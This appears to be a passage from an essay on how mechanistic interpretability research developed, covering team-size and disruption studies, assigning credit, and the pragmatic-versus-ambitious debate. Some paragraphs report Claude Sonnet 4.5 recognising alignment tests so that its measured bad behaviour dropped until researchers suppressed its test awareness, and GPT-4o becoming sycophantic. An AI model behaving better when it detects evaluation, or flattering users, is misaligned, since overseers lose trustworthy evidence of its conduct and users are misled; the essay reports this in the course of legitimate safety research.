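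Sharkey's history suggests a better version of the first premise, that the OpenAI team's choice of subject mattered a great deal, even if a paradigm was already available. The team had methods to borrow in 2020, but it was unusual in deciding to use them on artificial networks in such detail. Sharkey finds it surprising how few neuroscientists did the same, and credits the pioneers with seeing a field where few others did.

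It is also hard to say when the early period ended. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, on which Sharkey was a corresponding author, had other contributors from institutions including MIT, Tel Aviv University, the evaluator METR and Goodfire. Agreement among so many groups on a list of problems is a sign of normal science, though people can agree that a problem is unsolved without agreeing on what would solve it. Researchers still have no shared definition of a feature, and in 2026 some returned from studying latents to studying neurons. If small teams lead until a field settles its basic questions, they should still have an advantage now.

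### Small teams and disruptive papers

The best-known evidence for the second premise is a 2019 study in *Nature*, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors or together with them:

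$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only the references. If these are 6, 2 and 2, then $D = 0.4$, and the paper counts as somewhat disruptive. If every later work that cites a paper also cites its references, the score is negative, and the paper counts as developing existing work.

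Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) reported in the study's preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the overall effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes.

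Two details make the study less relevant to interpretability. The main consistent exceptions to its findings were fields such as computer science, where researchers publish mostly at conferences, which the data didn't cover. And among papers funded by major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans suspected that this might be because reviewers were cautious or because applicants had to stick to their plans. If so, small teams' advantage may come more from their freedom than from their size.

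Later critics argued that $D$ partly measures the length of the reference list. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a popular textbook. If three of the six works in $N_F$ cite the textbook too, and 30 other works cite it but not the paper, the score becomes (3 − 5)/40 = −0.05. The paper would seem to develop existing work, although its contribution is the same. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so this alone could lower their scores. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) analysed 7.8 million articles and found that the effect of team size was no larger than noise. With suitable controls, disruption rose with team size.

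In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers from teams of every size had reference lists of similar length. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive. Huang and Xie also proposed a measure that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. On this measure, the average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

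Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They showed that the new measure is seriously flawed because it gives an obscure reference as much weight as an important one. Suppose 1,000 works cite a paper and only 40 works cite one of its references. Even if all 40 also cite the paper, its score against that reference is (960 − 40)/1,000 = 0.92. With enough obscure references, almost any famous paper looks disruptive. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 had positive scores on the new measure.

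This reply supports only part of the original finding. When Lin, Yang and Wu compared papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to write papers that strongly develop existing work, but that doesn't show that small teams are more likely to write highly disruptive ones. Lin, Li and Wu had argued earlier, in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), that counting only five years of citations misses the late success of small teams. But Huang and Xie found their reversal whether they counted two years of citations or 30, so a short window can't explain it.

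Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested many plausible combinations of data and controls. They found a robust disadvantage for larger teams, but it was so small that they questioned its practical relevance. The research on disruption therefore only weakly supports the second premise, because the effect is small and even its direction is disputed.

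The original study also found that small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams drew on recent successes. This finding fits the premise better, and the dispute about $D$ doesn't directly affect it. The three Conjecture researchers are an example, since they drew on sparse coding, which dates from the 1990s, but one example is weak evidence. Evans told UChicago News that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. On this view, the advantage comes from having many small teams rather than from any one of them. The OpenAI group is famous because its choice worked out, so a fair test would also count the small teams whose unusual questions led nowhere.

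The third premise is easier to accept. For example, university researchers corrected the common reading of Anthropic's induction-head paper once they had public models and a clear definition to test. But a large field doesn't automatically run the most useful tests. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI points out that explaining a familiar kind of behaviour under a stricter standard is real progress, yet nobody wants to write a paper that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

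### Dividing the credit

Even a correct list of who published first could exaggerate the role of small teams at famous laboratories, because the attention their work attracts makes it look more original than it was. Sharkey traces the observation of polysemantic neurons in deep networks to an appendix of a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. He credits Olah as the first to emphasise, in 2018, the difficulty these neurons posed. Both contributions were useful, but readers who know only the later work would also credit Olah with the observation.

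Two teams published SAE results on language models within weeks of each other, so if only one of them had done the work, the field would probably have been delayed by only months. Without the people who started it, the circuits programme as a whole may have been delayed for longer. If neuroscientists had the methods and still showed little interest, other people were less likely to start the programme than to develop any of its later techniques.

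Mentored papers also blur the line between lab teams and the wider field. A simple rule can deal with all three problems, by dividing a result into four contributions and crediting each to the place where the people responsible worked at the time:

| Contribution | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Idea | Whoever first stated it clearly enough to test |
| Evidence | Whoever ran the tests that could have shown it to be wrong |
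| Tool | Whoever built what the researchers used |
| Correction | Whoever showed where the claim fails |

The attention a result receives doesn't count toward credit. A supervisor can share credit for the idea, but gets credit for the evidence only by doing some of the experiments. If two groups were about to publish the same idea, neither was essential to it, but both deserve credit for evidence because the second result is a replication.

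For example, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study hallucination in a MATS project supervised by Google DeepMind researchers. They stumbled on latents that seemed to respond to whether the model had any information about a person or thing. Steering the model with these latents in one direction made it invent answers where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, and steering in the other direction made it respond "I don't know" to simple questions it could answer.

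Obeso and Ferrando deserve most of the credit for the idea, because they noticed the latents without looking for them, and Google DeepMind deserves some for supervising them. Judging by Google DeepMind's account, the two researchers also produced the evidence. The teams inside and outside the labs that developed SAEs deserve the credit for the tool. In the same account, the company doesn't mention any correction. It names the two researchers but elsewhere calls the project "our entity recognition work", and someone who read only that phrase would credit a lab team with all of it.

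### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Since late 2025, researchers have disagreed openly about what the field should try to achieve. Those who take the ambitious approach aim to understand neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team once shared that aim but now favours a pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a problem that matters for safety and use whatever method works. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 ICML workshop to encourage this debate.

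Pragmatic researchers choose a long-term goal and then a "proxy task", a test on today's models that would show progress towards it. They try simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. They can still follow their curiosity, but the Google DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. The team adopted these rules partly because it spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful.

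The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of bad behaviour on its existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs, despite years of research, did no better than this vector. Google DeepMind's researchers note that the vector might also have contained something related to bad behaviour itself, which would inflate the 8%, but they don't think it did.

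Gao defends the ambitious programme with an analogy to debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it does this in new models that it trains to have very few connections. Gao acknowledges that such models can't themselves scale to the frontier. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can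 think of.

One commenter doubted that people can fully understand an AI system, since it absorbs far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter also asked why work that aims only to give better answers than other methods shouldn't be called pragmatic. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that once researchers compete with simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives is what scored well rather than what produced understanding. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

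The most valuable problems for pragmatic interpretability often involve new frontier models, which gives lab teams an advantage. Lindsey's team has only five members, and Google DeepMind attributes much of its success to early access to new models and private training data, along with good research taste. Under the pragmatic approach, projects on GPT-2 small, which has long been a standard model for outsiders, must also meet a higher bar because small models may have quirks that larger ones lack. But simple methods need little compute, so outsiders can use them on capable open-weight models.

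Ambitious work can begin on small models and may take years to produce results, which suits universities and nonprofits. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has one of the boldest projects. It wants to be able to analyse a language model's internal workings and predict how often the model will solve a certain kind of mathematics problem, a rate that can already be measured by testing. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the project fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year. Company researchers work on ambitious projects too, as Gao does at OpenAI, so neither programme is confined to one kind of institution.

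A third proposal would have AI do much of the work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant must first reduce the activations to a short list of concepts that people can read, then make its predictions from that list alone. It should improve with more compute and data, which would favour well-funded groups over small teams with unusual ideas.

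### Replies to the sceptics

Some people in machine learning doubt that either programme is worthwhile. In August 2025, Potts responded to their objections, including the claim that large networks are too complex to understand. Potts argued that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study more difficult systems without giving up. This is a good reason to try, though it doesn't show that anyone will succeed.

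Others say that interpretability hasn't improved AI. In response, Potts cited Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2013 used a new way of visualising an image network to design a better one. Potts also counted the informal analysis behind improvements to attention as interpretability. Including such analysis makes the argument easier to support, since nearly all careful engineering involves some of it.

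A related objection draws on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple methods with more compute eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. Potts answered that analysis can help researchers find methods that scale. For example, studying how transformers represent word order led to better ways of encoding position, which made much longer prompts possible.

Potts found the objection about safety the hardest to answer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or an activation to find or fix the problem. Potts would put most of the immediate effort into behavioural testing if responsible for judging whether a model was safe, while supporting serious long-term work on interpretability. Later that year, the work on Sonnet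 4.5 provided the kind of example Potts had lacked. The behavioural tests had stopped working because the model detected them, and five people with access to its activations partly repaired the tests before release.
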